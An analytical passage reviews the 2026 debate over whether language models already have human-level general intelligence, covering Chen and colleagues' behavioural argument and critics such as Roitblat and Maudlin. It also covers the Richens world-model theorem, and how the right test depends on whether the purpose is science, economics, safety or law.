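Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, think behaviour is enough. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, they argue that the best language models are already generally intelligent.

They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They point out that we judge other people by their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test is decisive. They think we should judge machines the same way.

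Chen and colleagues set out three levels of evidence for general intelligence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few humans achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues thought that leading models had reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

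Their standard amounts to the domain test, with domains defined by subject, and the task test, measured by the range of tasks covered, plus a high level of performance. They don't require efficient learning, which is central to Chollet's definition. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed one.

They also don't require autonomy or a body. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately but only when asked. People would also consider an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

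Some of these replies are weak. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues change their definition of general intelligence halfway through. They define it by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias to expect a machine to control a body. They could avoid this by defining "cognitive" to exclude movement, as some other definitions do, but their conclusion would then cover a narrower set of human abilities.

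Will Conner, another commenter, noted that Hawking had a body and made his own decisions, so he is a poor comparison for a system that has no body or aims of its own. Conner also finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. If so, the oracle is intelligent but not generally intelligent.

However, the oracle may be closer to autonomy than it looks. An oracle that only answers questions can't run a shop by itself, but a short program could ask it every minute what the shop should do next, then carry out the answer. The oracle still wouldn't have chosen to run a shop, but it would now detect when the milk was running out. If a short program can supply the initiative, the oracle's lack of it tells us little about its intelligence.

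The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues more broadly that the body matters to intelligence, because human learning begins in infancy with touch, movement and imitation, and abstract reasoning builds on these experiences. This is good evidence about how people become intelligent, but it would count against a machine only if intelligence could not develop any other way.

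Other critics reject the comparison with people. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, argues that human minds and language models are not directly comparable, because nature produced the human mind and we don't fully understand how it works, while engineers designed language models and know the principles they run on. Maudlin makes a similar point using an analogy with fruit. In a grocery store, a glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. We also rely on background knowledge when we judge that other people are intelligent, since part of our evidence is that they have brains like ours.

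This is a good reason to want more evidence about a machine than about a person, but it doesn't show that no evidence could be enough. When another commenter asked whether performance alone could ever be enough, Maudlin said no, because of the look-up table. But besides a machine's outputs, evaluators also know how big it is, what its developers trained it on, and something about what happens inside it.

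*Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that the question has no single answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. The scores for separate abilities in earlier sections fit this view better than they fit a single yes or no.

### Does success reveal the method?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. In a post summarised in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro adds that very different processes can lead to the same behaviour.

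Roitblat (2025) develops this last objection furthest in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. General intelligence would lead to correct answers, but so might memorisation or a trick that works on only one test, so inferring general intelligence from correct answers is a logical fallacy.

Roitblat also thinks that people do most of the work credited to AI. They choose the problem, the training data, the network's structure and the measure of success, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and compares the machine to a runner who drives almost the whole marathon course and then walks across the finish line.

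Roitblat gives the example of Bongard problems, in which the solver has to say what six drawings share that six others lack. A programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do well on a simplified version. The network saw five drawings from each group and only had to choose which of two further drawings belonged with the first group. Kharagorgiev had also first trained it on a million pictures made from 24 basic shapes. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence was Kharagorgiev's, which seems fair.

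Another example is less convincing. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. Roitblat suggests that developers could solve them by generating every grid that fits the puzzles' constraints and paying people to label the patterns. Even a five-by-five grid with ten possible colours has $10^{25}$ versions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 300 million years. Developers could label a sample instead, but the model would have to generalise from it, which is part of what the puzzles are supposed to test.

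The charge of fallacy is also too strong. Correct answers don't prove general intelligence, but much of science infers causes from effects. Scientists usually do this by designing a test on which the rival explanations predict different results. For example, if memorisation explains a model's score, the model should score lower on problems written after its training ended. Roitblat accepts that researchers will need carefully constructed experiments of this kind.

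One of Roitblat's predictions has already failed such a test. In 2025 Roitblat wrote that current models couldn't solve insight problems, which have to be looked at in a new way, unless someone had already published the answer. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In a model that plays a board game, they can search for the part that represents the position, alter it, and see whether the next move changes as if a piece had moved. If it does, the model is probably using a representation of the board and not just recalling common sequences of moves.

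### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent which can reach enough different goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. This partly answers the worry that a system might be broadly capable without understanding anything. The model in their proof is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each situation to each other situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for several things, including programs that generate video.

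Richens and colleagues make several assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other.
- The chance that an action leads from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes.
- The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.
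- A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to fix a machine in a given order of steps, or else find an engineer and report the fault.
- On every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would.

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities, without examining its parameters. Suppose we don't know how often pushing a certain button opens a door. We tell the agent to bring about either of two results in 100 pushes: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent's first move shows which result it is aiming for. We then repeat the question with 31, 32 and so on. If a competent agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 70, the chance that a push opens the door must be about 0.7.

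The general result limits the error in each estimate:

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

- $P$ is the true chance that a given action leads from one state to another.
- $\hat{P}$ is the estimate that we can extract from the agent's choices.
- $n$ is the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle.
- $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

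If $P$ is 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51-step goals reveals $P$ to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one reveals it equally well if it can handle 101-step goals. So even an agent that often fails must contain a good model if its goals are long enough.

The result doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also tested a version of their method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the proof's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model.

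Real environments are not finite, fully visible or unchanging, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a chatbot or a household robot. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers the case where the agent can't see everything.

The theorem doesn't exclude the look-up table. A table that listed a good action for every goal and every history would satisfy the assumptions, so it would contain a world model, which we could extract by offering it choices. Richens and colleagues write that the agent must have "learned" its model, but the table only stores what its makers learned. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

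The theorem does rule out a capable agent with no information about how its environment works. This helps Chen and colleagues, who answer the objection that language models lack world models by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. It doesn't help against Maudlin, who could accept that the table contains a world model and still deny that the table is intelligent.

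By combining their theorem with earlier work, Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment. Suppose a light and a fan in a building always come on together. A robot can reach any goal in that building without knowing whether the light's circuit controls the fan or the reverse. But if an electrician disconnects one of them, the robot needs to know which controls which. If a "domain" is a kind of environment, passing the domain test can therefore require causal knowledge that an agent doesn't need for new tasks within one domain.

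### Choosing a test for a purpose

Whether these counterexamples matter depends on why someone is testing for general intelligence. They matter most to a scientist who wants to know how intelligence works, because a look-up table and a mind would produce their answers in very different ways even if the answers were the same. For that purpose, evaluators need evidence about how a system learns and works internally, as well as how it performs.

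Someone forecasting unemployment has less reason to care how a system does its work. If a look-up table could do bookkeeping, it would put bookkeepers out of work just as a thinking machine would. The Mechanical Turk is different because it still relies on a paid human. Economic tests, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, are better for forecasting unemployment than tests of cognition.

Profit and job displacement are poor definitions of intelligence. Marcus points out in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that the iPhone has earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being an AGI, so profit can't be the criterion. Marcus also rejects counting the jobs that AI displaces, because the result depends on capital, wages and what the machine can do. A fall in wages could delay automation even if the machines stayed the same.

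For safety, the most important addition is autonomy. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AGI should stand for "autonomous general intelligence". Aguirre is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of the three. This makes sense for judging danger, because people can reject a bad plan from a system that only answers questions, but a system that acts for days without supervision may carry out the plan before anyone reads it.

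Autonomy in Aguirre's sense is different from Kyambadde's requirement that a system's competence be its own. A chess program that worked out its own strategy could meet Kyambadde's requirement without acting outside a game. A simple program that buys and sells shares unsupervised is autonomous even if a person wrote every rule it follows. Safety rules have to deal with both generality and autonomy, but a definition of general intelligence need not include autonomy. The same model can answer questions in one product and act unsupervised in another, and this change in how it is used does not seem to make its intelligence more general.

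The law has at least two uses for such tests. One is deciding which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act uses breadth for this, and a developer couldn't escape those duties by arguing that its system was only a look-up table. The other is deciding whether a machine could have duties itself. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that law can show what an agent must be able to do to take part in a system of rules instead of being someone's tool. For example, a system whose words have no connection to the shared world couldn't be a witness or make a contract. Bakshi treats these requirements as evidence about general intelligence too, and argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system meets them. But legal status is an uncertain guide to intelligence, since a company can make contracts without passing any test of intelligence.

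Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to stop aiming at AGI. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement, since people who use it often want different things. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on unfamiliar data. They also describe "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and whether it is worth building.

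The Swedish mammography trial supports part of their case. Its researchers could define success exactly, and the software helped radiologists find more cancers without being general. Marcus also wants companies to put more effort into specialised tools. These are arguments against making generality the goal of research, but regulators and users may still need to know how general an existing system is, whether or not anyone should have built it.

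Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to replace AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field does need a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague and contested as AGI, but it makes it harder to pretend that choosing a goal is a purely technical matter.
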